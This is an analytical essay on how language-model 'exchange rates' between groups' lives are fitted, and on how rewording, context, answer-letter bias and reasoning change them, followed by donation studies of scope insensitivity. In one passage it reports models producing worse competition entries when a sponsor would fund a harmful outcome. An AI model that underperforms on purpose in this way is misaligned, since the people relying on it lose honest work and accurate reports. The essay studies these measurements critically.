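A choice between two rescues involves no killing, so a model's answer should depend only on whom each rescue would save and how many. Mazeika and colleagues used such choices to fit a value curve for each of several groups of people, then calculated how many lives from one group a model treats as equal to one life from another. They call this the exchange rate. Their main result is that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The rate depends on both how strongly the model prefers one group and how steeply value rises with the number of lives, so a model that barely responds to numbers can have a very large rate even if its preference is mild.

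### From letters to utilities

A forced choice about lives might ask a model to choose between saving 600 Americans from a terminal illness and saving 500 Japanese people. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question ten times in one order and ten times with the options swapped, usually at a temperature of 1. Each pair produced 20 answers, so the measured probabilities come in steps of five percentage points.

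When GPT-4o had no strong preference, it tended to answer "A" regardless of the order of the options, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues argue that models express indifference this way when forced to choose. For example, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it consistently took the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Across many models, averaging the answers from both orders made the fitted utilities better at predicting choices not used in the fitting.

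The next step turns the percentages into utilities with a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and treats each choice as a comparison of two random draws, one for each outcome. The predicted probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its centre. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1.2 and 0.2 and a variance of 0.5 each, the gap between the averages is one standard deviation of the difference, and the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time. Raising the variance of one outcome to 3.5 doubles that standard deviation and lowers the prediction to 69%. A computer searches for the averages and variances that best match the recorded choices.

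The main experiment had 500 outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid strike, with two parameters to estimate for each, or 1,000 in total. The researchers asked about 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs because asking about all of them would have cost too much. They started with random pairs, fitted the utilities, and then mostly added pairs that looked close to a tie and involved outcomes they had rarely tested.

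The fitted utilities correctly predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's preferences on pairs left out of the fit. A simulated model that answered at random scored 50.3%. The largest models rarely had circular preferences, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that large models have coherent values. On how models value numbers, the result shows that GPT-4o's preferences mostly fit a single ranking.

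### A logarithm drawn through the averages

Only after this step does the number of lives enter as a number. "Ten Americans" and "a hundred Americans" start out as separate outcomes with unrelated utilities, and the researchers then fit a curve through the averages for each group X:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

The logarithm of 1 is zero, so b is the utility of saving one person from the group. The slope a sets how much utility rises as N grows. Going from 1 person to 10 adds 2.3a, and so does going from 100 to 1,000, although the first step saves nine more people and the second saves 900 more.

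Fitting the averages first doesn't force the utilities to rise with N, let alone logarithmically, so a smooth logarithmic curve is a finding and not an assumption of the method. Mazeika and colleagues say that the curve "often achieves a very good fit".

The paper's evidence for the logarithmic fit is limited. Its plot of the fit shows GPT-4o's utilities for different amounts of wellbeing given to particular individuals, measured in quality-adjusted life years (one is a year of life in full health), not its utilities for numbers of lives. The paper also excludes any individual or group whose curve had a mean squared error above 0.05 against the fitted averages, so the exchange rates it plots come only from cases where the logarithm fit well.

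An error of 0.05 means the fitted utility is typically off by about 0.22, which is small on a scale where utilities run from roughly −3 to 3. But on a flat curve with a slope of 0.2, an error of 0.22 is the difference between saving 100 people and saving about 300. A model that ignores numbers altogether would pass the filter most easily, because it would give every N the same utility and a logarithm with a slope of zero would fit perfectly.

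The paper reports no straight line or power function for comparison, even though it fits two rival curves to GPT-4o's choices between money now and money later and shows that one fits much better. A straight line or a square root would probably fit much worse than the logarithm if the averages are as close to it as the plot for wellbeing suggests, but a power function with a small exponent would not. At 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 lives, N^0.1 differs from its best-fitting logarithm by at most about 4% of the total rise, yet it gives the step from 100 to 1,000 nearly 60% more value than the step from 1 to 10. A fairer test would fit U(N) = b + c(N^α − 1)/α, which is a straight line at α = 1 and approaches a logarithm as α falls to zero. Mazeika and colleagues have released their code and data, so others could run this test.

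### Is the curve flatter than people's?

A fitted slope has units, as β does, so it can't be used to compare people with models. The ratio between two steps on the same curve has no units, which makes it a safer measure of curvature. The table shows the value added by going from 100 to 1,000 lives, divided by the value added by going from 1 to 10. For a power function with exponent α, this ratio is 100^α.

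| Curve | Second step ÷ first step |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 100 |
| Money, Tversky and Kahneman's participants (α about 0.85) | 50 |
| Square root | 10 |
| Payments to save birds, highest plausible α (0.1) | 1.6 |
| Payments to save birds, as measured (α of 0.02) | 1.1 |
| Logarithm | 1 |

Tversky and Kahneman's participants found $36 as good as an even chance of $100. The figure for money comes from this result, assuming they gave that chance a weight of 42%. The logarithm bends much more than the curve for money and is close to the curve for payments for birds. The curve for people's fear of disasters in Germany was flatter still, levelling off after 100 deaths.

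This puts GPT-4o near the insensitive end of the human range, but the comparison has two weaknesses. Household budgets limited the bird payments, while a model that picks "A" or "B" pays nothing. The ratio is also 1 for any logarithm, whatever its slope, so fitting only logarithms gives every model the same curvature. The paper's method can therefore compare how strongly models respond to numbers, relative to their noise, but not how much their curves bend.

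### How much of the bend comes from the noise

The 92% accuracy doesn't support the logarithm over any other rising curve. It measures only how often the fitted utilities rank the language model's preferred outcome higher, so any change to the utilities that keeps their order would give the same score. For example, replacing every average μ with e^μ would turn the logarithms into power functions and leave the accuracy at 92%. All the paper's findings about the curve's shape therefore depend on how often the language model chose each option and on the Thurstonian model's assumptions about noise.

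Some of these assumptions are harmless. If every outcome became twice as noisy, the fitted gaps would halve relative to the noise, but the curve would keep its shape. The problem is again noise that grows with the number of lives. The Thurstonian model can partly deal with this because it estimates a separate variance for each outcome. A judge who values every life equally, with noise whose standard deviation is 61% of each group's size, would save five people over one 90% of the time. The same judge would save 1,000 people over one only 95% of the time, because the noise grows as fast as the group does. A logarithmic judge with constant noise who saved five over one equally often would almost always save the 1,000.

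Very unequal pairs can therefore expose noise that grows in proportion to the numbers. If the noise grows slightly more slowly, as N^0.9, the straight-line judge saves the thousand 99.7% of the time, and the two judges' choices hardly differ. To tell them apart, the researcher then has to multiply both numbers by the same factor. For 5,000 people against 1,000, the straight-line judge would save the larger group 99.5% of the time, while the logarithmic judge would stay at 90%.

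The experiment's design makes such comparisons harder. The search for informative questions favours pairs that look like ties, and few of those set 1,000 people against one. Even when it includes such a pair, a judge with a 95% chance of saving the larger group will choose that group in all 20 answers about 36% of the time. Near-ties are the best questions for finding the point where two groups are equally good, which is necessary for calculating an exchange rate, but they provide little evidence about whether the curve bends or the noise grows.

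If GPT-4o always answers "A" when two options seem close enough, much of what the fit treats as random noise reflects the width of the range in which the model chooses by letter. For the car, that range includes $3,000 but not $1,000 or $10,000. If a similar range for lives covers a fixed ratio, so that the model treats 104 people and 100 as the same but not ten and one, the fitted curve will look logarithmic. The curve might look logarithmic even for a model that would have counted 104 as clearly better if the question had asked about the four extra people.

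Fitting the curves this way also assumes that the noise in one outcome is independent of the noise in another. This is doubtful for "100 Americans" and "101 Americans", because anything that makes the first look better should do the same for the second. A language model that compares the numbers will probably choose 101 every time. A logarithmic curve predicts that it will choose 101 only slightly more than half the time, but the accuracy score still counts that prediction as correct because it favors 101. If a model chooses consistently between numbers of people in the same country but less consistently between countries, a single set of utilities will be a compromise between the two patterns, and the fitted slope will depend on how many questions of each kind the researchers asked.

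The Center for AI Safety's newer *CAIS AI Values Dashboard*, which covers 2026 models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, drops the separate variances. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, the mathematics behind chess ratings, which gives each option a single strength and the same amount of noise. This does little harm for the dashboard's questions, which compare people, companies and countries and contain no numbers of lives. It would be a worse choice for a value curve, because any growth in noise as the numbers rise would make the curve look flatter.

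### Deriving the exchange rate

Two groups are equally good when their utilities are equal. If the curves for Japanese and American lives have the same slope a, and N_J and N_A are the numbers saved, then

a ln(N_A) + b_A = a ln(N_J) + b_J

Moving the logarithms to one side gives ln(N_A / N_J) = (b_J − b_A) / a. Writing Δb for the gap b_J − b_A, the exchange rate is

N_A / N_J = exp(Δb / a)

Δb is the fitted utility of saving one Japanese person minus that of saving one American. Dividing Δb by a converts this gap into extra lives. When a is small, the same gap converts into more lives, because it takes many more Americans to raise the utility by a given amount.

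Take a judge with Δb = 0.5 and a variance of 0.5 for each outcome. The two variances add up to 1, so at equal numbers the judge saves the Japanese group with probability Φ(0.5), or 69% of the time. That is a noticeable preference, but a mild one, and it is the same in every row of this table:

| Slope a | How often the judge saves ten people over one from the same country | Americans equal to one Japanese person |
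|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 2.7 |
| 0.2 | 68% | 12 |
| 0.1 | 59% | 148 |

The exchange rate for the judge in the bottom row is about 90 times as large as for the judge in the top row because its choices hardly depend on whether a rescue saves one person or ten. At equal numbers, it is no more biased towards Japan than the judge in the top row.

Flat curves also make the rate imprecise. An error of 0.1 in Δb changes the rate by about 10% when a is 1, but by about 65% when a is 0.2. In the third row, the judge picks each side between 45% and 55% of the time for anything from about 6.5 to 23 Americans against one Japanese person, and 20 answers per pair are too few to narrow that range. Pooling many pairs helps, but only if the logarithm is the right curve.

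When the slopes differ, the exchange rate depends on the number of people. Suppose the slope is 0.25 for Japanese lives and 0.2 for American lives, and Δb is still 0.5. One Japanese person is then equal to 12 Americans, but 100 Japanese people are equal to about 3,850, or 39 each. Starting from one American instead gives a rate of 7.4 Americans per Japanese person. Mazeika and colleagues combine the comparisons in both directions so that the published rates are reciprocal, which hides any dependence on the number of people.

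### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

Mazeika and colleagues report GPT-4o's exchange rates between lives in eleven countries, with Japan as the reference point. American lives ranked lowest, at roughly ten for one Japanese life, and Nigerian lives ranked highest. The blogger Arctotherium, in *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, describes the same results as showing that GPT-4o values Nigerian lives at roughly 20 times American ones. Mazeika and colleagues also found that GPT-4o would trade about ten Christian lives for the life of one atheist. They call these "morally concerning biases" and add that the model may deny preferring one country's people if asked outright.

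By the formula above, an exchange rate of ten means that Δb is 2.3 times a, which is also the value of going from one American to ten. So if the slopes and variances are equal, GPT-4o's preference for saving one Japanese person over one American is as strong as its preference for saving ten Americans over one. The strength of both preferences depends on the slope, but the paper gives the exchange rates for lives and not the slopes. The table shows two judges that both have an exchange rate of ten and a variance of 0.5 for each outcome.

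| Choice | Steep curve (a = 1) | Flat curve (a = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Americans over 1 American | 99% | 68% |
| 1 Japanese person over 1 American | 99% | 68% |
| 1 Japanese person over 5 Americans | 76% | 56% |
| 1 Japanese person over 10 Americans | 50% | 50% |
| 1 Japanese person over 100 Americans | 1% | 32% |

The steep judge has a severe national bias, but it responds to numbers and will nearly always save a hundred people over one. The flat judge has a much weaker bias, and its more serious fault is that it lets a hundred people die to save one about a third of the time. The phrase "willing to trade ten American lives for one Japanese life" fits both judges equally well, though it sounds like a description of the steep one.

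The two judges would also need different corrections. Training the steep judge to treat nationalities alike would remove most of the problem. For the flat judge, halving the preference between countries would lower the exchange rate from 10 to 3.2, but so would doubling the slope and leaving the preference unchanged. A developer who tracked only the exchange rate could therefore mistake greater sensitivity to numbers for less prejudice.

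GPT-4o is generally decisive. Across the 500 assorted outcomes, its more frequent answer to a question made up 90.3% of its replies on average, compared with 58.7% for a simulated model that answered at random. But most of those questions compared very different things, such as a kayak and a government shutdown, so they don't show how it chooses between ten lives and one. The ranking of countries is better supported than the size of the gaps, because a ranking doesn't depend on the slope. Either might still change if the questions were worded differently. Researchers who publish exchange rates could remove much of the ambiguity by also reporting, for each rate, how often the model saves ten people over one from the same group.

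## Whether fitted valuations survive new wording, contexts and tasks

An exchange rate describes what a model values only if it stays roughly the same when the question changes. Since 2025, critics and researchers have changed the wording, the permitted answers, the surrounding task and the stakes, and the preferences between groups have often shrunk or shifted. Few of these tests provide evidence on the other finding, that value rises slowly with the number of lives. The two findings need separate tests because an exchange rate depends on both the preference between groups and how quickly value rises with the number of lives.

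### Two pieces of news

Mazeika and colleagues' prompt presents its two options as "observations about the state of the world". Critics argued that a model could take this as a question about which news it would rather hear, rather than a choice in which one group lives and the other dies.

One critic asked GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, to choose between saving one person from terminal illness and receiving $30. The model took the money 68% of the time. When the critic asked why, it wrote that the $30 was a tangible benefit and did not indicate that taking it would mean someone's death. The answer is easier to defend if the options are read as news, since people recover from serious illness every day and strangers rarely hand out $30. But GPT-4o-mini nearly always saved the person when the order of the options was swapped, and Mantas Mazeika, the paper's first author, got a probability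 of more than 95% for saving the person when he tried the prompt. The critic then repeated the request and found that the model's probabilities jumped between about 60% for the money and 90% for the person.

The critic's argument about nationality doesn't depend on that example. News that somebody in Nigeria has been saved from malaria is good news, because malaria is common there. The same news from the United States also reveals that somebody caught malaria, which might mean an outbreak. A person could therefore prefer the Nigerian news without thinking that Nigerian lives are worth more. Mazeika replied that terminal illness exists everywhere, so learning that some Americans have it reveals nothing. His team had also tried adding "who would otherwise die", in case the model was taking into account the quality of each country's health care, and he said this made little difference to the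 size of the utilities.

### Spelling out who dies

The critic then reran the published code with a template that states both who is saved and who dies. The original template compared 600 Christians saved with 500 Muslims saved. Under the new one, the model had to choose between saving the 600 Christians while the 500 Muslims die and saving the 500 Muslims while the 600 Christians die. The table shows GPT-4o's fitted value for one life from each group under each wording.

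| Group | Measured against | Original wording | Deaths spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigerians | one Japanese life | 1.87 | 1.21 |
| Americans | one Japanese life | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Muslims | one atheist life | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Christians | one atheist life | 0.17 | 0.73 |

With the original wording, one Japanese life was worth 6.2 American lives, below the ten in the paper. When the deaths were stated explicitly, the figure fell to 1.7. The order of the groups did not change, and the critic concluded that the rankings may be stable but the sizes of the gaps are not.

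Repeating the information would not by itself have this effect. If a model valued the deaths in the same way as the rescues and added the two, the new wording would double both its preference between groups and the slope. Its choices would become more decisive, but the exchange rate would stay the same. So GPT-4o's preference between groups weakened relative to its response to numbers.

The rates give a clue about whether the slope or the preferences changed. If only the slope had changed, and it was the same for every group, the logarithms of all the rates would have shrunk by the same factor. For the nationalities, the factors are similar, at 3.3 for Nigerians and 3.6 for Americans, as a steeper slope would produce. For the religions, they are 1.8 for Muslims and 5.6 for Christians, so something else must have changed too, although rates this close to 1 are imprecise. A steeper response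 to numbers could therefore explain much of the fall in GPT-4o's national bias, even if its preference for Japanese people over Americans stayed the same. Checking this would require the fitted slopes, but the critic posted only the rates.

Mazeika replied that his team had deliberately not presented the options as mutually exclusive, and that each described a change from an assumed baseline. He said that prompts stating who dies describe different states of the world, so he would expect different utilities. He also argued that the options are clearly mutually exclusive when the prompt includes "who would otherwise die". The critic pointed out that the published code appears to draw the paper's chart from the version without that phrase.

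The replies are hard to reconcile. If the original question already implied that one group would die, spelling this out should have changed little, but it cut the American rate from 6.2 to 1.7. If the question didn't imply it, the paper's claim that GPT-4o would trade ten American lives for one Japanese life is unsupported, because nobody offered it that trade. Mazeika did agree that the models have no single utility function.

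### A neutral answer and time to reason

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that GPT-4o consistently valued lives equally across nationalities when it could choose a neutral option. They conclude that models largely construct their answers in response to how a researcher asks, so a forced choice doesn't reveal an existing preference.

GPT-4o's neutral answers are better evidence against a strong national preference than against a mild one, since a model with a mild preference might still call the lives equal. If the neutral answers reflect a mild preference, GPT-4o's high exchange rate came mostly from its weak response to the number of lives. The neutral answers might also come from instruction tuning, which teaches models to say that all lives are equal whether or not their other choices are consistent with that.

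Mazeika reported that rates also move much closer to 1 when models write out their reasoning before they answer. He compared the two sets of rates to people's quick and deliberate judgments, and argued that both count as values. The rates after reasoning probably matter more in practice, since people who ask a model to plan a rescue will usually let it reason first. The rates alone can't show whether they move closer to 1 because reasoning weakens the preference between groups, or because working out that ten is nine more than one leads the model to give the numbers more weight.

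### The same question put to newer models

In October 2025, the blogger Arctotherium (2025) used the paper's method on newer models and concluded that most of them value the lives of white people, men and law enforcement officers less than those of other groups. The results for race were:

| Model | White lives equal to one life from another group |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 8 for a Black life, 18 for a South Asian life |
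| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 12.5 for a Black life, 17 for a South Asian life |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | about 20 for any nonwhite life |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google), DeepSeek V3.1 | similar to GPT-5 |
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | roughly 1 |

All the models preferred to save women over men. One woman was worth about 1.5 men for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.35 men for GPT-5 Mini. Only DeepSeek V3.1 valued native-born Americans above immigrants, with one native-born American worth 6.5 immigrants. Arctotherium thinks only Grok's result was intentional. Later posts applied the same method to political affiliation, sexuality, and Israelis and Palestinians.

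The replication shows that GPT-4o is not the only model with large rates, but it used the method the critics objected to, so it doesn't answer their criticism. Some of the results also suggest that models respond to the connotations of a label. Among the immigration categories, Claude Haiku 4.5 valued "undocumented immigrants" most and "illegal aliens" second least, though both terms describe the same people.

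A rate can be misleading on its own. In the most extreme case, Claude Haiku 4.5 valued one undocumented immigrant as much as roughly 7,000 agents of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. With the same noise as in the earlier examples, that rate means it would save one immigrant over one agent 96% of the time if its slope is 0.2, and 81% of the time if its slope is 0.1. Both are strong preferences, but weaker than "7,000 times as valuable" suggests. Unless the questions compared thousands of agents with one immigrant, the rate also relies on the logarithmic fit holding far beyond the numbers tested.

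Arctotherium (2025) argues that these preferences matter because almost everyone uses models in their default state. That is a good reason to study defaults, but most people ask models to do tasks, not to choose between two sentences by answering with a single letter.

### The same choice inside an article or a vlog

Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities stayed similar when questions were translated into seven languages, rephrased, given different option labels or preceded by unrelated text. They also measured a model's utilities at several points in a long coding session and found little change. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) argue that such checks leave out the task the model is performing. They gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, the same choices with no task and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school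 essay or a video script. The models could reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing.

The experiment used 50 outcomes, such as averting one death in a particular region, receiving money or preventing a nuclear war. The researchers asked about every pair 20 times in each context and fitted a separate Thurstonian model to each context. The overall order was very stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and the outcomes about human life were among the least stable. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above averting a death for six of the seven world regions when writing a school essay, for two when writing a video script, and for none in the other contexts.

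Trhlik and colleagues also report that, for the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Some of this gap is noise, since noise alone would make the highest of five estimates larger than the lowest. They compared the effect of context with noise in a related experiment on preferences between countries. Changing the context gave significantly different choices in 37% of the tests on Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 10% for paraphrasing and 5% for changing the temperature.

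Their exchange rates divide one outcome's utility by another's, with "no change" set to zero, whereas Mazeika and colleagues count lives along a fitted curve. Suppose preventing a death has a utility of 2.0 in one region and 1.6 in another. The ratio is 1.25, but on a logarithmic curve with a slope of 0.2, it would take 7.4 lives in the second region to match one in the first. If a new context lowers the 2.0 to 1.8, the ratio falls to 1.13, while the number of lives falls from 7.4 to 2.7. If a model responds weakly to the number of lives, a shift in the ratio can therefore understate how much the context changes its trade-off between lives.

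This experiment shows that a model's preferences between regions depend on the context. But every outcome about human life concerned one death or one year of life, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model that barely distinguishes 104 people from 100 in a school essay would also do so in a news article.

### One ranking or several

Mazeika and colleagues treat a model's inconsistent answers as noise around one ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, propose that a model may draw on several internally consistent rankings. Switching between rankings can produce circular preferences even without noise. For example, a model that follows the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each two-thirds of the time.

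One study tested seven open models on 50 jokes, 50 characters from the Moral Machine, 50 cities (which is larger?) and 50 isotopes (which has the longer half-life?), asking about every pair in four wordings and both orders. One test used a rule that any single ranking with the same noise for every item must obey. If a model usually prefers A to B and B to C, it must choose A over C at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices. The models broke this rule more often than chance would explain in nearly every case, including when the wording and order stayed fixed.

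This counts against the equal-noise Bradley–Terry model behind the Center for AI Safety's dashboard, but less against Mazeika and colleagues' fit, which gives each outcome its own variance and so can break the rule too. Suppose three outcomes have averages of 1, 0.5 and 0 and variances of 0.05, 0.05 and 4. A judge with a single ranking would prefer the first to the second 94% of the time and the second to the third 60% of the time, but the first to the third only 69% of the time. Circular preferences would rule out both models. Chawla and colleagues give one example, in which GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

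They also fitted a model with up to five rankings and tested it on pairs they had left out of the fitting. It generally predicted choices at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains for the Moral Machine characters and the isotopes. On the Moral Machine, the effective number of rankings was 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B, 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B and 2.6 for human participants. DeepSeek's figure is close to the maximum of five, and the method recovered simulated rankings less well when there were five. Multiple rankings don't necessarily represent multiple sets of values. For isotopes, they can only reflect confused knowledge, because half-lives have correct answers.

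The Moral Machine comparisons were between single characters, so the study doesn't test how choices change with the number of lives. But a mixture of rankings could make a model look less sensitive to numbers than it is. Suppose a model saves the larger group in 60% of its answers, and in the rest considers only nationality, choosing at random when the nationalities match. It would save ten Americans over one American 80% of the time, and a thousand over one also 80% of the time. A single curve fitted to these answers would give almost no value to the extra 990 people, although most of the answers were decided by group size.

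### A fixed letter that looks like indifference

Researchers swap the order of the options, so a model that always answers "A" picks each option 50% of the time, the same as a model that values them equally. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (Won, Jang and Kim, 2026) measures how often this happens.

Researchers gave nine models 18 dilemmas about values, none involving numbers of lives, and asked each dilemma 20 times in each order of the answer options. They counted a model as locked on a dilemma if its most frequent answer letter was the same in both orders. A model answering at random would appear locked on about 34% of dilemmas, so only rates well above this suggest a real lock. Claude Opus 4.8 was locked on 61% through Anthropic's subscription command-line program, 39% through direct requests to the model, and 22% when it could reason. DeepSeek V4 Flash was locked on all 18 dilemmas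 through one program and on 22% with reasoning.

Always choosing the same letter may still mean indifference on some questions, as Mazeika and colleagues argue. But Opus became much less locked onto one letter when the researchers kept reasoning off and changed only how they accessed the model, so the software caused part of its apparent indifference. Won and colleagues claim that the locked answers do not measure values at all. They don't claim that the answers given after reasoning are the model's true values.

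Locking onto one answer letter would also distort an exchange rate. Suppose that when a model reads the options, it saves ten Americans over one 99% of the time, and one Japanese person over one American 84% of the time. A logarithmic curve fitted to these choices gives an exchange rate of 2.7 Americans to one Japanese person. If the model instead gives a fixed letter on 40% of questions, the percentages fall to 79% and 70%. The first falls more than the second, so the fitted slope drops by about two-thirds and the exchange rate rises to 4.5. The model then looks more biased and less sensitive to numbers, although its preferences are the same whenever it reads the options.

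### Lives saved as a reward for good work

If GPT-4o would trade ten American lives for one Japanese life, one might expect it to give Japanese lives ten times the weight when it compares charities, or to accept more dangerous workplaces in the United States. Critics noted that choosing between "A" and "B" does not test these predictions. Mazeika pointed to another experiment in the paper, in which models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, and tended to name the outcome with the highest fitted utility. He argued that what a language model writes is effectively what it does. Still, a question about a hypothetical fire is similar to the questions used to fit the utilities.

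Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model's fitted preferences affect its work. They fitted utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, over outcomes such as saving 1,000 people of some nationality from terminal illness or 60 giant pandas from dying. The fits predicted 94% of held-out choices. Each model then wrote essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for a competition. The model was told that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome taken from either the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking. Three other language models judged pairs of entries without knowing what was at stake.

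Entries written for a highly ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. Larger gaps in utility didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing an essay. Entries won 76.8% of comparisons when the prompt added an instruction to try hard, and 61.2% when it called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled", so the judges could detect better work. Models also wrote worse entries when the sponsor would fund something harmful, winning only 40.5% against a prompt with no sponsor, so the stakes could affect the writing even though the fitted preferences didn't.

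Models did no better work when promised that 1,000 lives would be saved than when the prompt put nothing at stake. This result can't show whether a value curve flattens as the number of lives grows, because the models' effort didn't respond to the outcomes at all. A model could also write equally well for every cause and still save the larger group when it has to choose between two rescues. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work by Slama and colleagues in which models' advice about donations followed the models' preferences, but effects on the quality of their work were mixed or absent. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models, and a model may not believe in the sponsor.

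### Which tests bear on the response to numbers

The critic's rewording and Arctotherium's replication both used choices between groups of different sizes, so their data could show whether the response to numbers is stable. But the published results are only exchange rates, which don't settle the question, although the reworded nationality results give a hint.

A dispute about the fitting method gives slightly more direct evidence. In the critic's reruns, the fitted utilities sometimes ranked receiving $600,000 above receiving $800,000. The critic believed that the models would get such pairs right if asked directly, and suggested building this into the fit. Mazeika replied that the amounts usually do come out in the right order when the models are asked about every possible pair. In his team's early tests, utilities fitted to only some of the pairs had a 90% to 97% correlation with those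 fitted to the full set.

That correlation is high enough to support a ranking of very different outcomes, but it is weak evidence for the shape of a curve. A logarithm can fit the averages and still badly mispredict a direct choice between 800 Americans and 600.

A direct test would keep the nationality the same and ask about ten people against one, 800 against 600 and 104 against 100. It would repeat these questions with the deaths spelled out, with a neutral answer available, inside different writing tasks, and with and without reasoning. If the model still saved the 104 only about half the time in every version, without always choosing the same answer letter, its weak response to numbers would extend well beyond one prompt. If spelling out the deaths made it save the 104 every time, the flat curves would mostly reflect the wording of the original question.

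## Donations and ratings as the number of victims grows

Donation and rating tasks present one group of victims at a time, so they can show how a model's response changes with the number of victims without making it choose between groups. The largest such study, by Raiyan, has 51,955 usable answers from 16 models, collected in March and April 2026. On average, the models gave less money as the number of victims grew, which Raiyan interprets as the same psychophysical numbing that psychologists have found in people. The decrease is probably real, but a small gift to a large crisis is a poor measure of how much a model values the people in it, and most of the study's experiments don't vary the number of victims on its own.

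### Less money for three million children

The experiment on numbers describes 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 100,000 or 3 million children in Mali who face severe hunger. Raiyan's main text casts the model as an evaluator for a charity, but in the appendix prompts, the model has just earned $5 for completing a survey and can give any whole number of dollars to Save the Children. A separate instruction tells the model that it is a participant in an economics study and should answer "naturally and honestly as a person would". A model that gives less to large groups may therefore be accurately imitating a typical donor.

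Across 2,492 answers, the average gift fell 28%, from $3.29 for one child to $2.38 for three million. Raiyan found that a logarithm fit the gifts better than a straight line (R² of 0.06 versus 0.02) and concluded that the curve is concave, with each additional victim adding less compassion than the one before.

But the fitted logarithm slopes downwards, whereas under diminishing sensitivity value would still rise. The R² and the spread of the gifts suggest that gifts shrink by about 11 cents for every tenfold increase in victims. The curve is also convex rather than concave, because it drops fastest at the start and then levels off. As a value function, it would make feeding one child better than feeding three million. This is closer to Slovic's collapse of compassion than to the slowly rising curves that Mazeika and colleagues fitted.

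A gift doesn't have to reveal a value function, though. Five dollars buys about as much food in a famine that affects three million children as in one that affects ten. A donor who counts every life equally and considers only what the money will do has no reason to give more in the larger famine. Raiyan expects a rational donor's gifts to rise with the number of victims, ideally in a straight line. That standard suits decisions about how much the world should spend on a famine better than decisions about how much of $5 to give.

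The $5 budget would hide even a logarithmic rise. If a judge gave $3.29 for one child and kept its gifts in proportion to the points scale, where each tenfold increase in victims adds a point, it would need $24.60 for three million. But the cap can't explain a fall in donations. *Evaluating Affective Objectives* (2026) summarises one explanation for why people give less as the number of victims grows, which is that they avoid feeling compassion for large numbers because it is painful and sometimes expensive. A model has no money to protect, so it more likely learned the pattern from text about charity, or produced it because the prompt asked for a human reaction.

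Raiyan presents the result as a replication of the curve that Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues found. But in Fetherstonhaugh's experiment, as Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021) describe it, the number of lives saved stayed the same and only the number at risk changed. Raiyan's prompts give the number at risk but never state how many children a gift would save, so compassion fade is the closer human parallel.

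Raiyan's prompts also vary more than the size of the group. The single child is "a child named Amara, aged 6", while the larger groups have no names. In another of the study's experiments, which always used a single child, adding only the child's age to a bare description raised the average gift by 38 cents. The difference in detail could therefore account for a good part of the 91-cent fall.

Naming the victim can't account for all of the fall in gifts. The average gift across all six group sizes was about $2.86, so if each size had a similar number of answers, the middle four averaged about $2.88. That is 50 cents more than the models gave for three million, though none of these groups had names. Adding a comparison, such as "enough to fill a large football stadium" for 100,000 children, raised gifts to the largest groups but did not remove the fall. Large numbers may mean little to a model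 without a comparison, as Hsee found with people.

### Models that ignore the number

An R² of 0.06 means that the number of victims explains 6% of the variation in gifts. Some of the rest comes from differences between models, since some usually give $5 and others about $3. Even if every model cut its gift by exactly 11 cents for each tenfold increase in victims, a difference of about a dollar between the models' usual gifts would keep R² at 0.06. The pooled R² therefore can't show how strongly a typical model responds to the number of victims.

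Raiyan's results for individual models are more useful. The number of victims explains 33% of the variation for Llama 3 70B and none of it for IBM's Granite 3.3 8B or Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, which Raiyan describes as total scale neglect. For Granite this probably reflects the $5 budget, because in the first experiment it gave almost $5 whether it read about one child or millions. Qwen3 gave an average of $4.29 and $3.40 in that experiment, so it could have given more. Qwen3 is therefore better evidence that a model can ignore the number of victims entirely, though a donor who thinks only about what $5 will buy would also ignore it.

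### One child or eight

Another experiment compares donations for one sick child and for eight, and varies the amount of detail given about them. With full descriptions, the average donation was $3.598 for one child and $3.594 for eight. Raiyan calls this "perfect quantity neglect" and concludes that a detailed enough story overrides sensitivity to numbers.

The difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 5 cents, so the true gap could be as large as 10 cents in either direction. Some models might also have given more to one child and others more to eight, which would cancel out in the averages. Without descriptions, one child received $3.33 and eight received $3.13. If the number of children influenced the models here, it lowered donations, so there was no sensible response to numbers for the descriptions to override.

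Descriptions raised the average gift by 46 cents for the group and by 26 cents for the single child. This is the reverse of the singularity effect that the psychologists Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov reported in 2005, in which details about the victim raised people's contributions only for a single child.

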